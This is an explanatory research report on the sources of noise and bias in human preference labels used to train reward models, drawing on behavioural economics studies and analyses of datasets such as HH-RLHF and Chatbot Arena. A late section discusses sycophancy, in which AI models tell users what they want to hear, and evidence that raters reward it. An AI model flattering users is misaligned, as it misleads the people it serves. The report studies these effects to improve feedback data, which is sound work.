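Most experiments on this question use choices about money, often between a safe option and a risky one. An experiment can separate precision from preference by using several comparisons. Suppose a person chooses the safe option 80% of the time in one comparison, 50% in another and 20% in a third. Halving the person's precision halves the log odds of choosing the safe option in each comparison, which changes the rates to 67%, 50% and 33%. A shift in preference toward the risky option that lowers all three log odds by 0.69 changes them to 67%, 33% and 11%.

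| Chance of choosing the safe option | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Half the precision | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Shift away from the safe option | 67% | 33% | 11% |

The first comparison alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but the third can, because noise moves the choice rate towards 50% while the shift moves it further from it.

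Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, built a mathematical model to separate changes in preference from changes in consistency. Each participant made choices both with and without a simultaneous n-back task. The three experiments covered gambles, choices between earlier and later rewards, and strategic interactions with other people. In all three, the added memory load mainly made choices less consistent and had less effect on preferences, both for individuals and for the group.

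Olschewski's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Psychological and cognitive foundations of economics*, defines consistency as how closely a person's choices fit a single utility function, meaning one fixed way of valuing the options. Choices can be consistent in this sense even if that function doesn't match the person's considered judgement.

A 2023 learning experiment, *The neurocognitive role of working memory load*, also found more random choices under load. Participants had to learn when to act and when to hold back. Load made their choices less sensitive to the difference in value between the two options and increased the rate of random choices unrelated to value. The review *Noise in Cognition* (2025) calls these random choices general lapses and distinguishes them from noise that matters more when two options are similar. Such lapses would cause raters to mislabel even some easy comparisons.

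### When random error looks like a preference

Economists often measure people's willingness to take risks with a list of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The riskier gamble becomes more attractive further down the list. The more often people choose the safer gamble, the more risk-averse they appear. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) argue in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* that random error can make this measure misleading.

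Suppose a person prefers the safe gamble in 3 of the 10 rows on a list but makes the wrong choice one time in five. On average, they choose safe in 2.4 of those 3 rows and, by mistake, in 1.4 of the other 7. The total is 3.8, so they look more cautious than they are. On a different list, where they prefer the safe gamble in 7 rows, the average is 5.6 + 0.6 = 6.2, so they look less cautious than they are.

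More generally, if a person would choose the safe option in k of 10 rows and has an error rate of e, the expected number of safe choices is k + e(10 − 2k). Error moves the expected count towards 5, so whether it makes the person look more cautious or bolder depends on the menu.

Andersson and colleagues tested this by giving Danish adults two lists of choices, about a year apart. On the first, a person who cared only about the average payout would make 2 safe choices. On the second, the same person would make 5, and a moderately cautious person would make more. Participants also had ten minutes to solve 20 visual puzzles, which tested reasoning rather than working memory.

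In the 2013 working-paper version, Andersson and colleagues report that people with higher puzzle scores made fewer safe choices on the first list (correlation −0.073, 1,756 people) and more on the second (0.114, 1,142 people). The correlation also changed sign among the 905 people with usable answers on both lists (−0.120 and 0.084). A stable link between ability and taste for risk should have the same sign on both lists. When the researchers combined the lists in a model that let both risk aversion and noise vary with ability, ability predicted noise but not risk aversion.

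These effects are small. A one-standard-deviation increase in puzzle score was associated with about 0.14 fewer safe choices on the first list and 0.14 to 0.2 more on the second. The reversal could also occur because people who find the lists confusing aim for the middle, which would be a habit rather than random error. Andersson and colleagues agree that earlier studies are consistent with this explanation.

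Random error should also make people switch back and forth between the columns, which aiming for the middle would not. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke et al., 2022) cites a study of 672 students in which about 5.7% did this. Students with lower reasoning scores did it more often (correlation −0.21), so at least some of the error is random.

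Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues also combined 62 results from 30 studies with 18,422 participants, and found no credible association between cognitive ability and risk aversion. In 58% of the results, a person choosing at random from the options offered would look risk-averse, and in 22.6% they would look risk-seeking. The ability tests measured reasoning, reflection and mathematics, so this is only indirect evidence about working memory.

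An auditor could easily make the same mistake with raters. Suppose the longer answer is better in 3 of 10 pairs. A rater who makes no errors picks the longer answer 3 times. A rater who errs at random one time in five picks it 3.8 times on average and looks biased towards length. If the longer answer is better in 7 of the 10, the same rater picks it 6.2 times on average and looks biased towards brevity. The auditor could avoid this by comparing the error rate in pairs where the longer answer is better with the rate in pairs where it is worse. Random error produces the same rate in both, while a bias towards length produces more errors where the longer answer is worse.

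### Do people with more working memory choose differently?

The 2023 analysis by Olschewski and colleagues is more relevant because it measured working memory directly. People with higher capacity made less noisy choices. The correlations between capacity and noise were −0.17 and −0.25 in two tasks done by students, and −0.25 in a task done by online workers. Squaring these figures shows that capacity accounts for only about 3% to 6% of the variation in noise.

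On average, working memory capacity was not reliably correlated with risk taking in the behavioural tasks (correlations of 0.01 and 0.07), but the results varied greatly between tasks. In a game where people earned points by pumping up a balloon that might burst, taking more risk usually earned more points, and people with higher capacity took more. In a card game where caution was the better strategy, students with higher capacity took less risk. This suggests that capacity helps people find the better option, whether it is risky or safe. But questionnaires about risk taking showed a small positive correlation with capacity (0.06 and 0.10), so people with higher capacity may also have a slightly stronger preference for risk.

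If higher working memory capacity makes choices more consistent, it should presumably also make people more likely to repeat them on another day. Olschewski and colleagues found no significant correlation between capacity and how much results changed among 171 students who did all the tasks twice within six months. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' traits barely predicted their inconsistency in PluriHarms.

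However, the retest is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample of 171 would miss a true correlation of 0.17 about 40% of the time. It also compared each person's overall level of risk taking, not individual choices. One task had 84 choices, so a person could make many random slips and still end up with a similar total both times. Olschewski and colleagues suggest that consistency within a session depends on attention and working memory, while stability over months depends more on whether preferences change.

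*Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* (Nitsch and Kalenscher, 2021) tested memory more directly by making people wait longer between seeing information and using it. The delay weakened their memories but did not make their choices less consistent. But the choices were indistinguishable from random ones, so their consistency could not have fallen much.

### Evidence that load also changes preferences

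Some experiments find that cognitive load makes people more risk-averse. In *Cognitive Load Increases Risk Aversion* (2016), people chose between pairs of lotteries with and without a simultaneous memory task, and were significantly more risk-averse when doing the task. Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2021), in *On the consistency of cognitive load*, put the same people under load in four ways: memorising numbers, remembering visual patterns, recalling sounds and working under time pressure. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues summarise research by Deck's team as showing that load makes people worse at mathematics and more risk-averse. Other experiments have found that load makes people less risk-averse or has no effect.

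Noise alone can raise the share of safe choices if the menu favours the risky option. But noise cannot explain all of the results in *Cognitive load and prefrontal neuromodulation shape exploration, risk-taking, and information seeking* (2026). This experiment used trivia questions as the load and combined them with real or sham electrical brain stimulation. With sham stimulation, load reduced the share of risky choices from 38% to 30%, whereas noise would have moved it towards 50%. With real stimulation, load reduced the share from 63% to 56%. These are drops of about 0.34 and 0.28 in log odds, similar to the constant shift in the bottom row of the earlier table.

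The participants learned about the options by trying them, so load may have changed what they learned rather than how much they liked risk. The stimulation itself also raised the share of risky choices from 34% to 59%. That effect is so large that it would be wise to wait for a replication. Still, the study is the clearest evidence here against the view that load only adds noise.

Such shifts may occur because safe options are often simpler. In the 2016 experiment, people responded faster when they chose the less risky option, but only when one option was safe. Andersson and colleagues note that some people may choose a guaranteed payment because it requires no calculation. Oberholzer, Olschewski and Scheibehenne (2023) study this tendency to avoid complicated options in *Complexity aversion in risky choices and valuations*. If it carries over to text, an overloaded rater may favour the answer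 that is easier to follow. This could counteract the habit of rewarding long answers, so the direction of the overall bias is hard to predict.

Memory load may also affect bias and accuracy differently. In *Working memory loads differentially influence frame-induced bias and normative choice*, Hinson, Whitney and colleagues (2019) offered people a choice between a sure option and a gamble that was sometimes better on average and sometimes worse. People avoided the gamble when its outcomes appeared as gains and favoured it when they appeared as losses. Load affected this framing bias differently from people's ability to choose the better option, so counting mistakes alone would not show how load changes the bias.

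### An experiment with ten people judging AI answers

None of the studies above involved judging AI outputs. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come closer, though they measured reasoning instead of working memory. Ten participants, all with university degrees, took a 20-item test of rational thinking. They then marked 25 of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions as correct or incorrect, and did so again in a second round. They judged each answer alone rather than in pairs.

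| Group | Same verdict in both rounds | "Bias deviation" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Lower test scores | 0.45 | 0.34 |

The difference is large, but the paper does not report how many of the ten participants were in each group. It also describes the groups by test score in the methods, but as legal experts and members of the general population in the results. A single doctoral student decided which verdicts were right.

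The "bias deviation" score is an error rate, so it doesn't show whether raters lean towards approval or rejection. It is the average of |F − G|, where F is the participant's verdict and G the correct one, each 0 or 1. Every mistake therefore counts as 1, whatever its direction. Suppose two raters each make 34 mistakes in 100 verdicts. One approves 34 wrong answers, while the other approves 17 wrong answers and rejects 17 right ones. Both score 0.34, although only the first leans towards approval. Averaging F − G instead would give 0.34 for the first and 0 for the second.

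The consistency scores aren't enough to tell whether people's errors were random or systematic. People who guessed on 16% of the answers and judged the rest correctly would make only random errors. They would have an error rate of 0.08 and give the same verdict 92% of the time, which are exactly the figures for the higher-scoring group. But people who got about 4% of the answers wrong every time and slipped at random on another 4% would have the same figures, even though some of their errors were systematic.

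The score of 0.45 is stranger, because no fixed probability of saying "correct" can produce an expected score below 0.5. A person who flipped a coin for every verdict would repeat about half of them, and independent errors at a rate of 0.34 would give 0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55. With so few people, 0.45 could be a chance result, or participants may have changed how they judged between the rounds. Either way, it is weak evidence about how ordinary raters behave.

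None of these studies measured the working memory of people who label answers for training. A useful experiment would test raters' memory spans and then have them compare pairs of answers where experts know which is better. The longer answer would be better in half the pairs, and some raters would have to remember a number while comparing. If this load raised errors equally for both kinds of pair, it would have made choices less consistent. If it raised errors mainly where the longer answer was worse, it would have shifted choices towards length.

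## How do people choose when they cannot tell which answer is better?

Some comparisons would be hard even for a rater with unlimited memory. If an answer cites a court ruling that the rater can't look up, rereading it won't reveal whether the ruling exists. The rater still has to choose an answer, and the label looks the same as one given with complete certainty. Research on gambles and guessing games suggests several ways people make such choices. Some add only random error, while others push choices in one direction.

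### Known and unknown odds

Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. A player names a colour, draws a ball from either urn, and wins a prize if the ball is that colour.

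Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this. Preferring the first urn when betting on red implies that the second has less than a 50% chance of producing red, and preferring it when betting on black implies the same about black. Both can't be true, because the two chances must add up to 100%. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

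A rater who has checked many of a chatbot's citations and found that about 7 in 10 were real faces risk when judging the next one. Most raters have no such figure. They may be unable to verify a claim, or may be comparing two programs in a language they don't know. The criterion can also be vague. If the instructions ask for the more "helpful" answer, a rater may understand both answers and still not know whether the developer would count brevity as helpful.

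If ambiguity aversion extends to raters, they will favour answers they can evaluate. They would prefer a plain answer of middling quality to a technical one that could be excellent or nonsense. That would be a shift (η) against answers that are hard to check, and many raters might share it because ambiguity aversion is common. It wouldn't always be an error, since a careful person may have good reason to distrust a claim they can't verify. But Ellsberg's results may not apply to raters, because a rater typically earns the same whichever answer is better, whereas a player in his experiment loses money by choosing the wrong urn.

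People also treat unclear odds as even. *Cognitive uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber's summary of their research for general readers, gives the example of Barack Obama in April 2011. Intelligence officers put the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan between 30% and 95%. Obama called it a coin flip, although the middle of that range is 62.5%. Enke and Graeber interpret this as a way of saying "I don't know". A rater who treated an unclear choice as 50:50 would pick each answer about half the time, which is random error.

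### Probability matching

Even when people know the odds, they often use them badly. In a classic experiment, participants predict which of two lights will flash next. The red light flashes 70% of the time, in random order. Someone who always predicts red is right 70% of the time. Most people instead predict red on about 70% of trials and the other colour on the rest, which is called probability matching. They are right about 58% of the time, because they correctly predict red on 49% of trials (0.7 × 0.7) and the other colour on 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

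In three experiments using hypothetical games, many of the more than 1,500 American university students matched their guesses to the odds instead of always choosing the likelier outcome. In one, students guessed the letters on ten shuffled cards, knowing that seven had an "a" and three a "b". Of the 397 students in the analysis, 264 guessed seven a's and three b's, and 133 guessed "a" every time. In the other two, 1,160 students chose a strategy for predicting 60 rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones. About 37% chose to match the odds, and another 37% chose to predict red every time. The rest chose strategies that relied partly on runs of one colour.

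In all three experiments, students who always chose the more likely outcome reported higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, than those who matched. The gap was 39 to 54 points, or about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The matchers mostly understood the odds but made a mistake in turning that knowledge into predictions. In the larger die experiment, over 95% of students in every strategy group agreed that red was more likely on any one roll.

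One explanation, described in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016), is that people quickly form an expectation of the overall outcome, such as seven a's and three b's, and make predictions that resemble it. *The smart potential behind probability matching* (Gaissmaier and Schooler, 2008) discusses another, that matching is a by-product of looking for patterns in random sequences. If 70% of outcomes are a's, any pattern that fits what a person has seen will be about 70% a's, and so will predictions based on it. As support, the paper cites studies in which a distracting verbal memory task made people more likely to predict the more frequent outcome every time, presumably because it stopped them from looking for patterns.

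*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* predicts that if pattern-seeking were the whole explanation, matching should become less common when there is no pattern to find or exploit. The card game seems to have offered no such pattern, because students wrote down all ten guesses without seeing any cards turned over, but two-thirds of them still matched. Pattern-seeking may explain more of the matching in games with lights, where people watch a long sequence.

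Higher test scores and a distracting task both go with fewer matched predictions because people name the likelier outcome every time for different reasons. Some work out that it is the best strategy, and others are too busy to do anything more complicated. Low capacity can therefore sometimes help. In 1997, Kareev, Lieberman and Lev found that people with lower short-term memory capacity were better at detecting correlations. They suggested that these people relied on smaller samples, which tend to exaggerate correlations. Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2006), in *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations*, consider the alternative that these people made simpler predictions.

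Someone who always predicts red does well until the odds reverse. *An ecological perspective to cognitive limits* (Gaissmaier, Schooler and Mata, 2008) argues that the success of simple strategies depends on the environment as well as on people's mental capacities. Similarly, if longer answers were usually better, a rater who always picked the longer one could beat a colleague who read both answers badly, but all of the first rater's errors would favour length.

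### What matching would do to preference labels

Suppose that everything raters can see about two answers makes it 70% likely that A is better. Raters who match that probability pick A 70% of the time. Their labels are right only 58% of the time, compared with 70% if they always picked A. The advantage of matching is that researchers can tell from the share of votes how confident the raters were.

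| Raters' confidence in A | Label accuracy if they always pick A | Label accuracy if they match | Score gap fitted to matched labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 50.5% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 2.20 |

If raters with the same information always pick the answer they think is more likely to be better, their vote is unanimous however confident they are. A reward model trained on these labels can't distinguish a slight hunch from near certainty. If raters instead choose each answer with the probability they assign to its being better, the Bradley–Terry model can recover the log odds of their belief from many votes, either on one pair or spread over similar pairs. Any single label produced this way is a poor guide to that belief.

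Matching adds only random error to raters' choices. It cannot by itself turn a majority against the answer they think is better, because they still pick that answer more than half the time. But if misleading evidence makes every rater 70% confident in the worse answer, most labels will favor the worse answer. Matching still limits the damage, because the reward model fits a gap of 0.85 in the wrong direction instead of learning from a unanimous vote.

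A split vote can also arise without any matching. Raters who notice different things may form different beliefs, and each may then choose the answer they think is probably better. We can't tell from the labels alone whether this or matching happened. The Bradley–Terry model also treats a 70% vote for A as a moderate difference in quality, but the raters may have thought A was either much better or much worse, depending on whether one of its claims was true.

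### How noisy perception becomes directional error

If people glance at a cloud of dots and guess how many there are, they tend to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, explain this as a sensible response to blurry perception. A person has a noisy impression of the number, called a reading here, and a prior expectation based on the numbers that usually come up. The best estimate is a weighted average:

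estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × prior expectation

w = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Here ν is the typical size of the error in the reading, and σ is how widely the true values vary around the prior expectation. (For quantities such as dots and money, the formula applies to logarithms.) If ν and σ are equal, the reading and the prior expectation each get a weight of 0.5. If ν then doubles, the weight on the reading falls to 0.2. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's estimates of the number of dots regressed more towards the middle when they did a second task at the same time, as the formula predicts.

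They apply the same idea to money. Suppose a person can take a sure payment or a 58% chance of a larger prize. On average, the gamble pays more if the prize is over 1.72 times the sure payment. But a person with noisy impressions of the two amounts pulls both towards the same prior expectation, which makes the prize seem closer to the sure payment than it is. The 58% chance of winning stays the same, so the gamble looks worse than it should.

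In their model, a person indifferent to risk accepts the gamble at least half the time only if the prize is at least (1/0.58)^(1/w) times the sure payment. That multiple is 1.98 when w is 0.8 and 2.97 when w is 0.5. So if the prize is twice the sure payment, someone with a w of 0.5 will usually reject the gamble, even though it pays 16% more on average.

Here the noise enters while the person is still sizing up the options, and the correction for it leads them to choose the worse option most of the time, whereas the slips discussed in the previous section only pull choices towards 50%. The direction of the error depends on the problem. When the amounts are losses, the same compression makes a gamble look better than a sure loss.

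Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices, with the same choices recurring in random order. After excluding one student whose choices the model didn't fit, they found that students whose choices responded less to the size of the prize also tended to be more risk-averse. The sample was small, and people could be both erratic and cautious for unrelated reasons. But Khaw and colleagues cite a replication by Garcia and colleagues (2018), in which people who were worse at comparing numbers of dots made noisier and more risk-averse choices about money.

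The theory also offers a different interpretation of the 2016 experiment in which a memory task made people's choices more risk-averse. Khaw and colleagues expect the precision of these impressions to depend on available working memory. On their account, the task could have caused the shift by making people's impressions noisier, without changing how much they disliked risk.

### Evidence that uncertain people fall back on a default

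*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023), the full research paper by the same economists, tests a similar weighted average on a larger scale. It replaces the prior expectation with a "cognitive default", the decision a person would make without thinking about the problem. In experiments with more than 3,000 online participants, people valued lotteries, worked out which of two bags some coloured balls had come from, and forecast the stock market. After each decision, they reported how certain they were that it was close to the best one. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty.

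People who were more uncertain responded less to the facts. When the chance of winning a lottery rose by 10 percentage points, people who reported no uncertainty about the lottery raised their valuation by about 7% of the prize, while those who were 50% uncertain raised theirs by only about 4%. As a result, uncertain people valued unlikely prizes too highly and likely prizes too little. When Enke and Graeber made the problems harder, for instance by writing probabilities as arithmetic expressions, people became more uncertain and their answers moved further towards the middle.

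In the abstract of a 2019 version, Enke and Graeber report that more uncertain people compressed probabilities more strongly under both ambiguity and risk. In that version, they also experimentally changed the location of the default. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) describe the model in similar terms, with people putting more weight on the default when they have difficulty updating their beliefs.

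These results fit two accounts. Each person might shift every answer towards the default, or might think carefully on some occasions and guess on others. Enke and Graeber accept both, since the two accounts predict the same average answers. They have no theory of where the default comes from, and assume only that it lies somewhere in the middle.

How uncertainty affects preference labels depends on the rater's default. If the default is the middle of the scale, "equally good", greater uncertainty pushes choices towards 50–50, and the error is random. Error becomes directional only if the rater expects one kind of answer to be better before reading either closely.

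### A confident answer that is worse

Suppose a confident answer is worse than a hedged one, with a quality difference of −1. The rater's prior expectation is +1, because confident answers have usually been better. A careful rater gives their reading of the difference a weight of 0.8, so their average estimate is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, which has the right sign. A hasty rater has a noisier reading and gives it a weight of 0.4. Their average estimate is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = +0.2, so the confident answer seems better. With these numbers, the average estimate changes sign when the weight falls below 0.5.

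Readings vary, so neither rater will make the same choice every time. If σ is 1, these weights correspond to typical reading errors of 0.5 for the careful rater and 1.22 for the hasty one. Assuming each rater picks the answer with the higher estimate, their error rates are as follows.

| Rater | Errors when the confident answer is worse by 1 | Errors when it is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, no prior lean | 2% | 2% |
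| Hasty, no prior lean | 21% | 21% |
| Careful, expects +1 | 7% | 1% |
| Hasty, expects +1 | 66% | 2% |

Haste adds errors equally on both sides when raters have no prior lean, so a majority of hasty raters would still find the better answer. If raters already favour confident answers, almost all of the added errors favour the more confident answer, and adding more hasty raters would make a wrong majority more certain.

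Precision and shift, treated separately earlier, both depend on noise in this model. If m is the prior expectation, the precision is 1/ν and the shift is νm/σ² (on the scale of the normal curve, which differs slightly from log odds). More noise lowers the precision and, unless m is zero, increases the shift. Less capacity can therefore produce bias by making the reading noisier, without changing what the rater values or expects.

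Opposed expectations would largely cancel out, like the opposed shifts among the 101 raters. If half of the hasty raters suspected bluffing and expected confident answers to be worse by 1, the average error rate when the confident answer is worse would be 34%, and a majority vote among many raters would still usually be right.

A rater with an accurate prior expectation can also make fewer errors overall by relying on it. If the true differences vary around +1 with a spread of 1, the confident answer is better in about 84% of pairs, so even a rater who couldn't read either answer would usually be right to pick it. But the remaining errors are concentrated in pairs where the confident answer is worse, and a reward model needs those pairs to learn that confidence and quality are different. The expectation would also become wrong if chatbots later learned to sound confident regardless of quality.

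### Does cognitive ability matter, and do raters behave this way?

Enke and Graeber's results give little support to the idea that people with lower cognitive ability fall back on a default more often, particularly when the odds are unclear. Participants took a short visual reasoning test, scored from 0 to 4. Each extra point was associated with cognitive uncertainty about 2 percentage points lower in the lottery task, but with almost no difference in the belief task or the stock market forecasts. A university degree made no clear difference either.

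This doesn't rule out an effect of ability on noise, because cognitive uncertainty is self-reported and a person can be confident in a wrong answer. When participants faced the same problem twice, those who reported more uncertainty changed their answers more, but the correlations were modest (0.27 for lotteries and 0.30 for beliefs). These figures also don't measure ambiguity aversion, because a person might be certain that they prefer the urn with known odds. The SAT results are clearer, but they concern choices where people already know the odds.

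None of these experiments involved raters judging AI outputs, and probability matching is the finding least certain to transfer to that task. Experimenters usually find it by asking people for many predictions about the same kind of random event, with known odds. A rater's next pair may be about a different subject, and no odds are given. A rater who picks A on 70% of similar pairs may be matching, or may have good reasons to treat the pairs differently.

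The weighted average is more likely to apply to raters, because it requires only that their impressions are noisy and that they expect something before they read, both of which seem likely. But the experiments used quantities such as money and probabilities, for which researchers know the right answer and can estimate what people expect. An answer's quality has many dimensions, and raters may have conflicting expectations about length, tone or formatting. Whether hasty raters share a bias depends on which of these expectations they have in common.

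## Do different raters make the same mistakes?

One way to find the tendencies raters share is to look at what they reward across a whole dataset. If a preference for long answers appears across thousands of pooled labels, averaging has not cancelled it out, though raters may sincerely like long answers rather than be making a mistake.

### Finding out what raters reward

Most studies test for a suspected bias, such as length. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to find the features in seven preference datasets.

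Movva and colleagues turn each answer in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. The researchers keep the description only if a second language model, applying it to 300 other pairs, gets results that correlate with the feature.

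Up to this point the method ignores which answer people chose. The last step relates the choices to each feature:

log odds of choosing A = a + b × (difference in the feature) + c × (difference in word count)

If b is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than other answers of the same length. This formula has no term for quality, unlike η + βΔ, so if better answers also tend to have more headings, b will be positive for headings even if raters never notice them. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, where a mistake would be easiest to prove.

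The features predict choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scores 0.766, so a few simple features account for much of what it learns. In one dataset, raters explained their choices in writing. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. The table shows some results that bear on possible shortcuts.

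| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
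| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without criticism | +12 |

HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset. In Community Alignment, raters chose among four answers written to reflect different values. The Reddit data are votes on people's comments, not on AI answers.

### Length

Movva and colleagues held length constant, so they didn't measure its effect. Other studies suggest that raters favour longer answers only modestly. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model following a rule to prefer the longer answer agreed with people in 57.1% of Chatbot Arena comparisons and 57.7% of those in PRISM.

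A rate of 57% corresponds to log odds of about 0.29. If all of this came from using length as a shortcut, most raters would reject a shorter, better answer roughly when raters would otherwise have chosen it less than 57% of the time. On easier pairs, most would still choose the better answer.

Averages also hide some of the pattern in how raters respond to length. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, raters had a slight tendency to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. A fixed bonus for every extra word would therefore describe these raters badly.

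The best evidence that length sometimes misleads raters comes from *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025). An influence function estimates how much a single training label affects the finished model. The researchers used one to pick out 100 labels in HH-RLHF that looked most affected by length. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, then judged the pairs again without seeing the original choices. The originally chosen answers often contained factual errors, and the rejected ones were more accurate. The original raters presumably didn't want wrong answers, so they may well have relied on length instead of checking the facts. But the researchers deliberately selected suspicious labels, so this result doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

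### Formatting

Structured formatting and a direct, on-topic answer are the only two features that predict choices consistently across the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied. Formatting also has the largest effect in the table, a penalty for paragraphs in Community Alignment (−48 points). If raters share any of these tendencies, the preference for structured formatting is the most likely one.

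It is less clear that the raters are making a mistake. One Community Alignment rater preferred a list of stops for a cycling trip because the format made the route easier to read and understand. That is a good reason, and the rater would probably give it again after more thought. Bullet points might also make a weak argument look organised, but the analysis can't show whether raters overlook more errors in a list than in a paragraph. Testing this would require putting the same error in both and counting how many raters notice it.

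### A confident tone

The strongest evidence that different raters make the same mistake concerns confident writing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave chatbots hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. One group of online workers scored the quality of the texts from 1 to 5, a second marked whether they contained specific types of error, and a third scored how assertive they were. The researchers collected judgements on 1,500 texts and checked 300 examples of each error type themselves.

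The workers missed factual errors overall, but they missed more when the text was assertive and fewer when it was hesitant. They reported more factual errors in hesitant texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. The hesitant texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. These results are averages over many workers, so pooling their judgments did not remove the mistake.

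A preference for confident writing doesn't explain this, because the second group judged whether the facts were wrong, not which text they liked. Inattention probably doesn't explain it either. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed workers from the same website some answers written for a different request as an attention check, and the workers rated them lower than the other answer over 97% of the time.

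The third group's assertiveness scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the first group's quality scores. Different people gave the two sets of scores, so the correlation can't come from individual workers letting one score influence the other. But better texts may simply sound more confident, and Hosking and colleagues say that they can't determine which way the influence runs. They also acknowledge that their error checks are not strictly unbiased. The workers scored each text instead of choosing between two, so the experiment doesn't show how many preference labels would change.

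Results from the datasets are more mixed. HH-RLHF raters penalised uncertainty by 14 points, but that feature also includes deflecting the question, which a rater may reasonably reject as unhelpful. PRISM participants, who were encouraged to discuss contested subjects such as abortion and religion, disliked definitive opinions. Raters may prefer confident answers on factual questions but not on questions about values.

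### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The best-known early evidence that raters encourage it comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma's team analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this match as one of the best predictors of people's choices.

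A newer test suggests a weaker effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chosen answers were slightly more validating on average, and the difference was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The clearest sign that raters prefer agreement for its own sake would be a preference for it when the user is wrong. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, chosen answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference.

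*ELEPHANT* (2025) looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice, most of them from PRISM. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to suggest indirect action or to accept the user's framing of the problem. These raters seem to have rewarded a kind manner more clearly than acceptance of the user's assumptions.

The effect is clearer in experiments that deliberately make an assistant sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers, in both hypothetical and live chats. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions.

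The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can reveal a preference for a feature only if its answers differ in that feature. If both answers to a request are about equally agreeable, raters have little chance to reward agreement, however much they like it. The small effects in existing datasets may therefore understate how strongly raters would favor an openly flattering answer.

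### Position on the screen

Human raters show little sign of favouring one side of the screen. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual study, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two answers swapped. Raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, and neither position had a particular advantage. A choice based on position would change after a swap, so position can have decided only a small share of the verdicts. The *Cheems* raters also showed no significant preference for either position.

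*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a 5.1% difference in favour of the second answer. Raters may have remembered the second answer better because they had just read it, a problem that shuffling the order would largely remove. Alternatively, stronger models may have written more of the second answers, in which case there is nothing to correct because raters were choosing better answers.

### Liking a feature or using it as a shortcut

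Sometimes a feature predicts raters' choices even though they neither like nor dislike it. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked for. One user wanted ideas for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes. The raters' choices were probably right, but a reward model trained on them could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even when they are relevant.

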